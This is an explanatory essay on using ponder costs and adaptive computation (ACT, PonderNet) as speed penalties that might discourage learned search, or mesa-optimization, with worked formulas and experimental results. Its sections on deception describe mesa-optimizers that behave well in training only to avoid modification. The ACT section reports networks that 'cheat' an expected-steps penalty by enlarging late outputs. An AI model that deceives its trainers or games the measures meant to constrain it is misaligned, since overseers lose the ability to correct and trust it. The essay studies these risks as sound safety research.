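# Ponder costs and adaptive computation as a speed penalty on learned search

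## The case for penalizing computation

A speed penalty is any term in a model's training objective that grows with the computation the model uses on an input. Engineers mostly add such terms to save money and time, since a network that stops early on easy inputs is faster and cheaper to run. Some AI safety researchers have suggested also using them to discourage learned search, in which a model generates options, scores them against a goal and picks the best one. They argue that a model is less likely to develop such a process if it has to finish quickly during training. The concern is that a learned search process may pursue a goal that no programmer chose.

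*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) set out the argument and introduced most of its vocabulary. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through candidates, such as plans or actions, for ones that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. The optimizer was the person who looked through possible designs and chose this one.

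Training a neural network is an optimization process, usually gradient descent, that searches for parameter settings with a low loss. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this process the base optimizer. The resulting model may sometimes be an optimizer itself, searching over options for those that score well on an internal objective. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart of "meta". Learned search is search that training produces inside a model, without a programmer writing it. The tree search in the go program AlphaGo is not learned, because engineers wrote it by hand.

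### Search that nobody wrote

In one of the paper's examples, training rewards a program for printing the path through one long, complicated maze. The program could store a list of every turn, but for a path with 10,000 left-or-right turns, the list would take 10,000 bits. A general path-finding routine takes only a few lines of code and can solve every maze. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if the base optimizer favours short programs, it might find this routine, which is a mesa-optimizer, after training on only one maze.

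The search routine is short but slow, because it has to explore dead ends before it finds a path, while reading out the list of turns takes only one operation per turn. A selection process with a simplicity prior, meaning a bias towards programs with a short description, therefore favors the routine, while one with a speed prior, a bias towards programs that finish sooner, favors the list. An explicit speed penalty can create a speed prior, and so can a small fixed number of layers, which requires no extra term in the loss.

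Search becomes a safety problem when its objective differs from the one the programmers intended. Evan Hubinger gave an example on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research. A model is trained on small mazes that each have a green arrow at the exit, and is later given larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. During training, a model that learned to search for the exit behaves identically to one that learned to search for the arrow. In the larger mazes, the second model uses its skill at solving mazes to reach the arrow instead of the exit.

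### Work in training and work at run time

Hubinger and colleagues explain why training might produce search, rather than good heuristics directly, by measuring optimization in bits. A process applies one bit each time it halves the set of policies still under consideration, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. They hypothesize that reaching a given level of performance consistently always takes some minimum number of bits. The base optimizer can apply these bits during training, by tuning heuristics that have to serve for every task, or the trained model can apply them at run time, to the single task at hand.

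The paper gave Go, chess and shogi as examples of games where tuning alone did not scale. The best programs in 2019 combined learned heuristics with hard-coded tree search, and the paper suggested that a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally, given reasonable limits on computation. Later work makes this harder to judge. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers to approximate a strong search-based chess engine. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), the result plays at grandmaster strength without hard-coded search. Playing strength alone doesn't show whether the training turned the engine's search into heuristics or the network runs some compact search within its layers. If the training produced heuristics, that would show how far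 precomputation can go in a game where the 2019 paper suggested it would achieve little.

In hard-coded search, training compute can replace run-time compute at a measurable rate. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) varied the size of the tree search that trained agents ran on a 9 × 9 board. At equal playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the run-time compute needed by a factor of about fifteen, down to a floor where the tree has a single node. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) repeats these figures and notes that AlphaGo could not have beaten top human players without its run-time search. How to split a fixed compute budget between training and run time is now a general design question, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) extends to repeated sampling, longer reasoning and verification. The board-game figures don't show whether gradient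 descent builds a search of its own when nobody supplies one.

### The toy model, with a charge added

The paper turns the choice between the two levels into a small formal model. An environment contains N task instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. P is the optimization power of the base optimizer, in bits, and is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The trained model applies x bits of search to each instance at run time. Producing a model capable of that uses up f(x) of the base optimizer's bits, and the remaining P − f(x) go into tuning the policy directly, spread evenly over the N instances. Each instance therefore receives

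(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in all. The base optimizer selects the x that maximizes this sum, with the constraint that P − f(x) cannot fall below zero.

Because tuning is divided by N, each instance gets less of it as the environment becomes more diverse, while x still counts in full on every instance. The best choice therefore shifts towards search. The authors compare plants, whose simple responses evolution had to tune across a great range of situations, with animals that work out a response on the spot.

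They acknowledge that the model is rough. They assume that the cost f(x) does not depend on N, on the grounds that an optimizer looks much the same in any environment. The value of N depends on how finely one divides an environment into instances. The formula also omits the upper limit that available run-time computation places on x.

The paper leaves f unspecified and puts no charge on run-time search. The following worked example does both; it is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Let f(x) = x² and P = 100, and subtract a charge c for each bit of run-time search. The base optimizer now maximizes

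(100 − x²)/N + x − cx.

Setting the derivative, −2x/N + 1 − c, to zero gives x* = N(1 − c)/2. The totals in the table exclude the penalty because it affects which model training selects but is not part of that model's task performance.

| Instances N | Charge c | Search per instance x* | Tuning per instance | Total bits per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 9.4 | 11.9 |
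| 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 3.75 | 8.75 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The penalty reduces search, and at c = 1, where the penalty on each bit of search equals what that bit contributes, no search remains. The loss of performance depends heavily on the environment. The full penalty removes a fifth of the total optimization with 10 instances and half with 20.

For these values of N, the total is 100/N + N(1 − c²)/4, so the penalty reduces it by Nc²/4 bits per instance. Search falls linearly as c rises, while the loss grows with the square of c. Half the full penalty therefore removes half the search for a quarter of the full loss. A light penalty is a decent tradeoff here, because most of the loss comes from removing the last of the search.

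The constraint on P starts to matter above N = 20. With 40 instances and no charge, the formula gives 20 bits of search, but 100 bits of training can produce a model capable of at most 10. Any charge up to 0.5 then has no effect. Search stays at 10 bits because a bit of search still helps more than the tuning it displaces.

### What the paper conjectures

Hubinger and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as delegation, in which the base optimizer hands part of its work to the model. A penalty on the model's running time makes delegation more expensive. The base optimizer then has reason to do more of the work in advance, by computing useful heuristics during training. The hypothesis reads, in their words, that "penalizing description length will favor mesa-optimizers while penalizing time complexity will disfavor them". (They add a conjecture about minimal boolean circuits in the same spirit,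 and label it speculative.)

The paper also describes a limit to the hypothesized effect of penalizing time. An ordinary network already works under an implicit time penalty, because it must finish all its computation by the time it produces its output. A model that can store intermediate results and return to them avoids part of this penalty. A recurrent network is a simple example, since it passes activations from one time step to the next. Stored state therefore favours mesa-optimization, and limiting the steps before each output is less effective if the model can continue an unfinished search while computing the next one.

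"Risks from Learned Optimization" deliberately makes this case on theoretical grounds, without experiments. Mesa-optimization was expected mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and there seemed to be no good way to check a given network for it, since "optimizer" had no precise general definition and there were few tools for looking inside networks. The paper's toy model also differs from real training. It lets the base optimizer pick the best x outright, whereas gradient descent proceeds by small local improvements and may be unable to reach an excellent solution if everything around it performs badly. The paper calls this issue reachability. A speed penalty changes which solution is best, but it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent can get from search to heuristics.

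In the toy model, once P is large enough to cover the best x, more training power only adds tuning. Hubinger later argued on AXRP, however, that more training compute would make mesa-optimizers more likely, because long training selects more strongly for simple models and search is a simple procedure. He also basically agreed with Filan's summary of his view, which was that he predicts developers will select for short descriptions and put little pressure on running time. If so, a speed penalty has to be strong enough to overcome the prevailing bias toward simple models.

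The effect of a computation penalty depends heavily on its mathematical form. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) compares formal versions of the simplicity prior and the speed prior from algorithmic information theory. The Solomonoff prior, which favors simplicity, gives a program of length |p| bits the weight 2^(−|p|). The paper's speed prior, a variant of one that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, divides this weight by the running time t. This is equivalent to a penalty of |p| + log₂ t bits, so doubling the running time adds only as much penalty as lengthening the program by one bit.

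This penalty is gentle. Suppose a lookup table of a million bits answers in one step, while a search program of 10,000 bits runs for a billion steps. The logarithm of a billion is about 30, so the search program's total is about 10,030 bits and the table's is about a million, and this speed prior overwhelmingly favours search. If the penalty were one bit per step, the search program's total would be about a billion and the prior would favour the table. Penalties in actual training, starting with the ponder cost of Adaptive Computation Time, can also grow in proportion to the number of steps, so results about formal speed priors do not automatically carry over to them.

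### Steps, operations and description length

A penalty on computation could count serial steps or total operations. Serial steps are operations that have to wait for one another, which in a neural network means successive layers or repeated passes through the same layers. Total operations also include those done in parallel. Suppose a search has to score 1,000 options. A network that scores them one at a time needs 1,000 steps. A wide enough network can score them all in one step, plus a few more to compare the results, using roughly the same number of operations. A penalty on serial steps would therefore be large for the first network and very small for the second.

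On AXRP, Hubinger distinguished the total computation a network uses from the time it takes to finish. A wide, shallow network may use a great deal of computation and still finish quickly, so a speed prior in his sense would favour it. He expected selection for shallow networks to work against search. Depth lets a network produce candidates and then refine them over successive layers. On this view, a penalty on steps mostly affects search in which each round builds on the last.

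The 2019 paper hypothesizes that penalizing description length, as distinct from computation, pushes towards search. Regularization penalizes description length by penalizing the parameters themselves, and sharing weights between parts of a network has a similar effect. Applying the same weights repeatedly keeps a network's description short and also supplies the serial steps that search needs, and the paper lists recurrent networks among the architectures more likely to yield mesa-optimizers. A speed penalty on such a network therefore works against the search that its design favours.

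### Less search, or less deceptive search

The broader hope for speed penalties is that models will learn less search of any kind and use heuristics instead. Filan objected to Hubinger that a fast lookup table could reproduce a dangerous optimizer's behaviour exactly and would be just as dangerous. Hubinger answered that training would be very unlikely to find such a table, since it would have to store the results of complex optimization for every situation, including ones outside the training data. His answer is fairly convincing for diverse environments, where the table would be enormous, but in the toy model those are also the environments where giving up search is the greatest disadvantage.

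A narrower hope is that a speed penalty will eliminate deceptive search without eliminating search altogether. A deceptive mesa-optimizer performs well in training only to avoid modification, so that it can pursue a different objective later. This requires extra reasoning, which takes time. Hubinger and colleagues thought a time penalty seemed to disfavor deception, but they could not estimate how strongly. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that even a heavy penalty does not rule it out.

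The paper calls a time penalty a "double-edged sword" because it could reduce search overall and still make the remaining search more dangerous. Working out how each action affects the base objective takes computation, and a model can save some of it by pursuing a convenient proxy instead, such as the green arrow. The paper compares this to a child who avoids stubbing its toe because it hurts. A child that cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Under a time penalty, training might therefore select a model that pursues a proxy over one that pursues the base objective, even if the second would perform better without the penalty.

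### Four questions for existing methods

Adaptive computation methods let a network vary how much it computes, and many penalize it for computing more, so they offer some evidence on the broader hope. The evidence is indirect because their designers usually wanted efficiency and did not look for mesa-optimizers. How much evidence a given method provides depends on four questions.

1. What does the method charge for? It may count serial steps, operations or words of written reasoning, or a predicted number of steps that differs from the number the model really runs.
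2. How does the network respond? A falling step count could mean that heuristics have replaced search, as the hypothesis predicts. It could equally mean that the same search now fits into fewer and busier steps, or that the network stops early and gets hard inputs wrong.
3. What stays free of charge? If width, stored state or the work inside each step costs nothing extra, search can move there.
4. What capability does the model lose, and on which inputs? The toy model predicts the largest losses where tasks differ most from one another, so an average score over easy and similar inputs could hide most of the damage.

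## Adaptive Computation Time

A standard recurrent network updates its internal state once per input, however hard the input is. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let networks repeat the update a variable number of times before moving to the next input, and added a penalty for the repetitions to the training loss. Ideally, a network would use the fewest steps that solve the problem, but finding that number in general would require solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Adaptive computation time (ACT) instead trains the network to balance accuracy against speed.

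### The halting rule

For each input, the network applies its update function to its state, then applies it again to the result. A binary flag on the input marks the first pass so the network can distinguish a new input from a repeated one. Every step uses the same weights, so extra steps add computation but no parameters.

After step n, a small extra output called the halting unit turns the current state sⁿ into a number between 0 and 1:

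hⁿ = σ(W_h sⁿ + b_h)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and W_h and b_h are learned parameters. Computation stops at the first step N where the running total h¹ + … + h^N reaches 1 − ε. Graves set ε to 0.01. Without ε, a network could never stop after one step, because a sigmoid never reaches 1.

The halting values also serve as weights on the steps. The last step is the exception, as it receives only what the earlier ones left over, which is the remainder

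R = 1 − (h¹ + … + h^(N−1)).

The weights therefore add up to exactly 1 and form the halting distribution. Suppose the halting unit produces 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4:

| Step | Halting value | Running total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The total passes 0.99 at the third step, so N = 3 and R = 0.2.

The network's output is the weighted average of the outputs from all N steps, and it carries forward an average of the states, with the same weights, to the next input. Graves preferred averaging to picking one step at random because random stopping adds noise to the gradients, and this noise builds up over a long series of halting decisions. But averaging assumes that a blend of two states represents a blend of their contents. He expected this assumption to matter less as training converged, because the weight would tend to concentrate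 on a single step.

### The ponder cost

Graves argues that a network with no limit on its steps would naturally ponder each input for as long as possible, to put off making predictions and incurring errors. His ponder cost for one input is N + R, and the ponder cost P of a sequence is the sum over its inputs. Training then minimizes

L + τP

where L is the ordinary task loss and τ is the time penalty. In the example above, the ponder cost is 3.2.

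The formula includes the remainder R because gradient descent can't reduce N directly. N is a whole number that usually stays the same when a halting value changes slightly. R varies smoothly and can be lowered only by raising the halting values before the last step. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016), which extends ACT to image networks, explains that this makes computation stop earlier.

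The ponder cost is therefore only an approximate count of steps. For a run of three steps, it ranges from just over 3 to 4, depending on the last step's weight. For a single step it is always 2, because no earlier step has reduced the remainder. For two steps it is only 2.02 if the first halting value is 0.98, so the second step adds just 0.02 to the ponder cost, though its weight in the average is also only 0.02.

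The cost also jumps wherever N changes. Suppose the second halting value is 0.5 and the third is large enough to end the computation. With a first value of 0.48, the total after two steps is 0.98, so the network needs a third step and the cost is 3.02. Raising the first value to 0.49 brings the total to 0.99, so the network stops after two steps with a remainder of 0.51, and the cost drops to 2.51. The paper described the ponder cost as smooth until several readers pointed out these jumps.

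Graves ignores the jumps and treats N as a constant when computing gradients. In the example, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.01 where the real fall is 0.51. For every step n before the last, the gradient of the total loss with respect to the halting value is

∂L/∂y · (yⁿ − y^N) + ∂L/∂s · (sⁿ − s^N) − τ

where y is the output and s is the state. Raising hⁿ moves weight from the last step to step n. The first two terms measure how this changes the task loss, and the third is a constant push of size τ towards stopping earlier. The last step keeps its weight only if it improves on the earlier steps by enough to outweigh that push.

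The gradient is zero for the last step. When a network stops after one step, that step is also its last, so the halting unit gets no training signal from that input. The gradient also contains no information about what a second step would have produced, because the network never ran one. Updates to the shared weights might still bring the halting value back below 0.99, but only as a side effect of other changes.

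### Charging for expected steps

In a footnote, Graves reports that networks learned to "cheat" when trained to minimize the expected number of steps, which might seem a more natural penalty. This expectation treats hⁿ as the probability of stopping at step n, given that the network has not stopped before. The probability of stopping exactly at step n is then hⁿ times the product of (1 − h) over all earlier steps. The networks set the first halting value just below the threshold, kept the following ones at zero and produced a high value only at some much later step. This put almost all of the stopping probability on step 1, even though the networks kept running well past it.

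Suppose the halting values are 0.98 at step 1, zero at steps 2 to 9 and 0.5 at step 10. The probability of stopping at step 1 is 0.98, and at step 10 it is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The penalty is therefore 0.98 + 10 × 0.01 = 1.08, even though the network runs ten steps because the running total passes 0.99 only at step 10. ACT's actual ponder cost for these values would be 10.02.

The late steps have very little weight in the average, but the networks offset this by making their late outputs and states much larger. With the weights above, an output at the tenth step that is 1,000 times the size of the first contributes about ten times as much to the average.

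This is a clear case of training exploiting a gap between the loss and the computation a network runs. The loss penalized the expected number of steps, while the exit rule determined how many steps the network ran. This happened with only small recurrent networks and ordinary gradient descent, so any proposal to restrain a model with a speed penalty has to ensure that the penalty tracks real computation.

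A penalty on the expected time step is safer when later outputs cannot grow. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) apply this penalty to an image classifier, but the network averages class probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Even so, they note that their measure of time captures how much the network relies on later steps, not how much computation it skips by halting early.

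### Graves's experiments

Graves tested ACT on four synthetic tasks and one real text dataset. He trained 20 randomly initialized networks at each value of τ and compared them with networks without ACT. The parity task used a simple recurrent network, and the others used LSTMs, a type of recurrent network with memory cells. On the synthetic tasks, he counted a sequence as wrong if it contained any mistake. A cap of 100 steps per input (20 for addition) prevented very long runs early in training, and the trained networks used far fewer steps than the cap allowed.

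In the parity task, the network received a vector of 64 entries, each 1, −1 or 0, and had to decide whether the number of ones was odd. It received the whole vector at once, so without ACT it amounted to a single hidden layer of 128 units. Its average error was almost 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a τ of 0.03 or less, average error fell below 5%.

At intermediate penalties, the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of bits. When the penalty τ was too high, the number of steps stayed flat and errors rose sharply on the harder vectors. At very low penalties, the networks varied widely in how many steps they took, and some used far more beyond about 32 bits. Graves took this as a sign of an inefficient algorithm.

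The logic task gave the network two bits and a chain of one to ten logic gates, such as AND and XOR, to apply in order. Each result then served as an input to the next chain. The error rate was about 0.2 without ACT and close to zero with ACT for every penalty τ up to 0.01. At higher penalties, the networks used only one step and behaved like networks without ACT. Some networks also took more than ten steps to evaluate a single gate, so ACT does not guarantee a low step count on easy inputs.

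In the addition task, the network read up to five numbers of one to five digits and kept a running total. The ACT networks solved the task at every τ in the grid. The number of steps grew about linearly with the number of digits, and at the highest penalties the networks used close to one step per digit, as an efficient version of long addition would. Unusually, the networks with higher penalties needed fewer training examples.

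Sorting required much more extra computation for a given reduction in error. The networks read 2 to 15 random numbers, one at a time, and then listed their positions in order from the smallest number to the largest. ACT reduced the error from around 12% to around 6% at the best τ, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation. Most of the extra steps came near the end of the input, presumably because the networks did most of the comparisons there. Until then they had to hold the numbers in their state, which the ponder cost does not penalize.

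On the last task, predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, ACT made little difference to the error. The networks used few extra steps, mostly at the spaces between words and at punctuation marks such as commas and full stops. They did not use extra steps on random ID numbers, where more computation could not have improved the prediction.

### Precomputation or a better algorithm

None of these tasks requires search as Hubinger and colleagues use the word. A network that adds two numbers follows a procedure and never scores alternatives against an objective. The experiments can still test part of the 2019 hypothesis, which is that a time penalty moves work from run time to training.

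The parity and logic tasks show some signs of this. Graves speculates that higher penalties lead networks to compute the parity of larger chunks of the vector at each step and then combine the results. For logic, he suggests that networks learn the combined truth table of several gates in a row. This would be precomputation, since training would work out the effect of a group of gates once and the network would then apply it in a single step.

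The error rates in the logic task fit this account. Networks without ACT, and those with high penalties, began to fail abruptly on chains of more than five gates, so five may be the most that a network can learn as one operation. With ten kinds of gate, there are 100,000 possible chains of five and ten billion of ten, so a network that relied on stored combinations would quickly run out of capacity. The toy model in the 2019 paper also supports this account, because precomputation becomes less effective when the cases are many and different. Chunking remains a guess based on step counts and error curves, because the ACT paper does not examine the networks' internal algorithms.

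The addition results are evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis. Under the highest penalties, the model used an efficient version of the step-by-step procedure, with about one step per digit, rather than a store of heuristics. If learned search behaves similarly, a moderate speed penalty might make a model search efficiently rather than stop searching.

Even one step per digit is not the minimum. *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto, 2018) repeated the parity and addition experiments and added a network that always takes the same number of steps. It counted a task as solved at 98% accuracy.

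| Model | Parity solved | Parity, average steps | Addition solved | Addition, average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, τ = 0.1 | No | 1.00 | No | 1.01 |
| ACT, τ = 0.01 | Yes | 1.81 | Yes | 5.08 |
| ACT, τ = 0.005 | Yes | 2.03 | Yes | 6.74 |
| ACT, τ = 0.001 | Yes | 2.04 | No | 11.91 |
| Fixed, 2 steps | Yes | 2 | No | 2 |
| Fixed, 3 steps | Yes | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Fixed, 5 steps | Yes | 5 | Yes | 5 |

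A network fixed at three computation steps could learn to add numbers of up to five digits, but every ACT network that solved the task averaged at least five. The ponder cost therefore did not lead them to the faster solution. That solution was probably harder to learn, since the fixed network needed 997,000 training steps to solve addition with three computation steps, about twice as many as with five.

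The fixed networks also matched or beat ACT overall. On parity, a network with two fixed steps solved the task after 22,000 training steps, while the quickest ACT network took 53,000. Much of ACT's advantage over a plain recurrent network may therefore come from having extra steps rather than from adjusting their number to each input.

The parity results also show that a network can do a lot of computation within one step. About two steps were enough for vectors with up to 64 nonzero entries, because a layer of 128 units processes many entries in parallel. In ACT, a step adds the same amount to the ponder cost whether the network is narrow or wide, so extra width does not increase the penalty.

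To measure how far width and depth can substitute for time, Butkus and colleagues trained recurrent image classifiers with separate penalties on channels, layers and time steps. With no penalty on channels or layers, raising the time penalty from zero to its maximum reduced accuracy only from 0.88 to 0.85. When both were heavily penalized, the same change reduced it from 0.54 to 0.38. Developers of a large model could probably accept a penalty on serial steps because the model can do the work in parallel, but for the same reason the penalty might not restrain the model much.

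Penalizing depth changed which images their networks got wrong, while penalizing time had little such effect. The authors consider this consistent with extra time steps refining an answer without changing the method that produces it. Classifying small images is very different from search, but the result gives no sign that a time penalty pushes a network towards a different kind of solution.

### Sensitivity to the time penalty

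Graves calls the method's sensitivity to τ a weakness and offers no general way to choose τ. He suggests that the choice could be more principled if computation and error were measured in a common unit, such as money.

The parity results at τ = 0.1 show that choosing the right time penalty is not the only difficulty. A network that performs at chance on parity has a cross-entropy loss of about 0.69 per example. Going from one step to two raises the ponder cost by at most 1, which adds at most 0.1 to the loss. Solving the task in two steps would therefore lower the total loss by almost 0.6, but the network that Fojo and colleagues trained ended up using one step and never solved it.

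The gradient formula suggests an explanation. Early in training, the second step does not help yet, so the constant push of size τ dominates and raises the first halting value. Once the network stops after one step, the halting unit gets no signal that would reverse the increase. In the 2019 paper's terms, the better solution is hard to reach. A speed penalty can therefore remove a useful computation even when keeping it would give a lower total loss, including the penalty.

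The outcome also depends on training details other than the penalty. Graves found that addition was solvable at every penalty he tried, while Fojo and colleagues failed to solve it at both 0.1 and 0.001. They followed his setup, except that their learning rate was ten times higher and they did not use parallel asynchronous updates.

In *Learning to Reason with Adaptive Computation*, Neumann, Stenetorp and Riedel (2016) used ACT in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model very rarely stopped after one step, even under a high penalty, and the best penalty changed when they switched sentence encoders. The adaptive model averaged five steps and reached 82.7% accuracy, versus 81.7% for four fixed steps and 81.0% for eight. However, a simpler attention model without repeated steps scored 83.8% when they implemented it themselves, so the adaptive steps were not clearly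 worth the extra computation.

The ponder penalty had almost no effect in some networks. In *Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning*, Eyzaguirre and Soto (2020) added ACT to a network that answers questions about images and normally runs 12 steps. It averaged 3.2 steps without a penalty, although a network without one would be expected to ponder for as long as it could. Six different penalties made no visible difference to the step count. On a second dataset, ACT averaged 2.15 steps without a penalty and 1.99 with the highest one. Eyzaguirre and Soto attribute the weak effect to ACT's non-differentiable stopping rule. With their differentiable version, the step count fell from 3.69 to 1.63 as the penalty rose.

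Developers sometimes copy a value of τ from earlier work. Zhang and Klabjan (2018), in *Layer Flexible Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the value of 0.001 from Graves's experiments when predicting the prices of exchange-traded funds. They describe ACT's benefits over plain recurrent models as marginal. Because that value was tuned for very different tasks, it is hard to tell whether ACT or the choice of τ limited the gains.

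The problem has persisted at larger scale. *LT2* (2026), a paper on looped language models, reports that small changes in the penalty can switch a model between one iteration on every token and the maximum number, and its authors trained with a fixed number instead. *PonderNet* (2021) likewise calls ACT unstable, and criticizes its gradient for computation as biased. (The name has also spread to a different mechanism. In *Less is More* (2025), "ACT" refers to a learned rule that shortens training on each example, while at test time the network always runs the full number of steps.)

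### Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time

Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017), in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, restated the method as a probability model. They treat the number of steps z as an unknown quantity and give it a prior distribution that favors small values:

p(z) ∝ e^(−τz), for z from 1 up to a maximum L.

The halting rule is trained to maximize the average of log p(y | x, z) + log p(z), where x is the input, y the correct answer and z the number of steps. The log prior, log p(z), is −τz plus a constant, so each step lowers the objective by τ, much as in ACT. The authors describe ACT as an ad hoc approximation to this model.

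This makes the ponder cost an explicit speed prior, though it differs from the formal version that Filan, Hutter and Leike analyzed, which halves a program's weight whenever the running time doubles. An ACT-style penalty is milder for short computations and much more severe for long ones. With τ = 0.01, going from 10 steps to 20 reduces the weight in the probabilistic model by only about a tenth, but going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 divides it by about 22,000.

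The model penalizes the expected number of steps, a penalty that Graves's networks learned to evade. Figurnov and colleagues confirm that simply averaging over the steps fails in deep networks for the same reason. In their full model, the network samples a stopping point and uses only the output from that step, so enlarging the late outputs has no effect when the network stops early.

Sampling brings back the noisy gradients that Graves had wanted to avoid. The tests used image networks that make up to 1,344 halting decisions per image, one for each position in each block of layers. REINFORCE, a standard method for training with random choices, was competitive with up to 84 decisions, but its accuracy deteriorated quickly beyond that. A smooth approximation worked better. It gives each random choice a value between 0 and 1, usually close to one end. Networks trained this way matched ACT's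 balance of accuracy and computation.

The authors then switched to a simpler exit rule, under which a network stops as soon as its halting probability exceeds 0.5. Their own networks performed almost as well as before, while networks trained with ACT lost at least 5% accuracy. This counts against Graves's expectation that the halting weight would concentrate on one step. The ACT networks still spread it over several steps, so their answers depended on the average across those steps, and stopping early left out part of it.

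## PonderNet

ACT blends the outputs of all its steps into one answer. The network in *PonderNet*, by Andrea Banino, Jan Balaguer and Charles Blundell of DeepMind, answers from a single step, which it picks at random using learned probabilities. This removes the loophole that Graves found when he penalized networks for their expected number of steps. PonderNet's penalty also compares the network's halting distribution with a target distribution, so it is only partly a speed penalty.

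### Stopping at random

After each step n, the halting head outputs λ_n, the probability of stopping now if the network has not stopped already. As in the expected-steps penalty that Graves tried, the probability of stopping exactly at step n is

p_n = λ_n · (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2) … (1 − λ_(n−1)).

Suppose a network may run at most four steps and the halting head outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 after the first three. The probability of stopping at step 1 is 0.2, at step 2 it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and at step 3 it is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. The remaining 0.08 goes to step 4. The expected number of steps is 2.28.

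Once trained, the network stops after each step n with probability λ_n and outputs that step's prediction. The same input may take two steps on one run and three on the next, but over many runs the average number of steps approaches the expected number, unlike in Graves's experiment.

During training, the network runs all steps up to a maximum N, even if it would probably stop earlier, so the method saves computation only after training. Training several such modules in a row would also take a lot of computation, because the loss needs a term for every combination of stopping points. According to the PonderNet paper, this computation grows exponentially with the number of modules, while in ACT it grows linearly.

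### A loss for every step

The training loss is

L = Σ p_n · ℓ(y, ŷ_n) + β · KL(p ‖ p_G)

where y is the correct answer, ŷ_n is the prediction after step n and ℓ is an ordinary task loss such as cross-entropy. The first term scores each step's prediction separately and then averages the scores, using the halting distribution as weights. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) calls this the per-step loss, as opposed to a mixture loss, which scores one prediction made from a blend of the states.

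PonderNet closes the loophole by averaging the steps' losses instead of their outputs. A late step with a stopping probability of 0.01 has only 1% of the weight in the loss, so enlarging its output no longer helps. A network that puts 98% of its stopping probability on step 1 needs a good answer at step 1.

PonderNet's halting head also gets a better training signal than ACT's. Even when PonderNet would probably stop after one step, training includes the loss from the second step, so gradient descent can shift halting probability to the second step if its loss is lower.

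### The charge inside the KL term

The second term of the loss is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The target p_G is a geometric distribution, which comes from a constant probability λ_p of stopping at each step. Its mean is 1/λ_p steps if the number of steps isn't capped. The weight β scales the KL term.

PonderNet states that its training does not "explicitly minimize the number of computing steps" but encourages the network to explore different stopping points. It argues that efficiency follows naturally as a form of Occam's razor. However, expanding the KL term shows that it contains a penalty on the number of steps.

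With at most N steps, and the prior rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1,

p_G(n) = λ_p (1 − λ_p)^(n−1) / Z, where Z = 1 − (1 − λ_p)^N.

By definition,

KL(p ‖ p_G) = Σ p_n ln p_n − Σ p_n ln p_G(n).

The first sum is −H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the halting distribution. Entropy is zero if the network always stops at the same step, and it rises as the distribution spreads out. In the second sum, ln p_G(n) equals ln(λ_p/Z) + (n − 1) ln(1 − λ_p), and averaging over p replaces n with the expected number of steps E[n]. This gives

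KL(p ‖ p_G) = ln(Z/λ_p) − H(p) + (E[n] − 1) · (−ln(1 − λ_p)).

The KL term has three parts. The first is a constant, the second rewards spread in the stopping time, and the third is a linear penalty of −ln(1 − λ_p) for every expected step after the first. The KL term is therefore a speed penalty combined with a reward for unpredictable stopping times.

Figurnov and colleagues used the same kind of prior, and their penalty τ is exactly −ln(1 − λ_p). They left out the entropy because including it would have given them a distribution over step counts, and they wanted one best number for each input at test time. Banino and colleagues include it and sample the stopping point from the resulting distribution.

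In the parity experiments β was 0.01, so the charge that reached the loss was small:

| λ_p | Mean of the uncapped prior | Charge per step in the KL term | Charge per step in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 0.105 | 0.0011 |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.693 | 0.0069 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 steps | 2.303 | 0.0230 |

The last column is roughly comparable to ACT's time penalty τ, since each multiplies a number of steps and the product is added to a cross-entropy loss.

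### When stopping sooner costs more

The reward for spreading out the halting probabilities can outweigh the penalty for extra steps. With λ_p = 0.5 and at most four steps, the prior's probabilities are 0.533, 0.267, 0.133 and 0.067. The constant term in the penalty is ln 1.875, or about 0.63 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), and each extra step adds 0.69 nats.

| Halting distribution | Expected steps | Charge for steps | Reward for spread | KL |
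|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always step 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Always step 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.32 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.32, 0.08 | 2.28 | 0.89 | 1.26 | 0.26 |
| Same as the prior | 1.73 | 0.51 | 1.14 | 0 |

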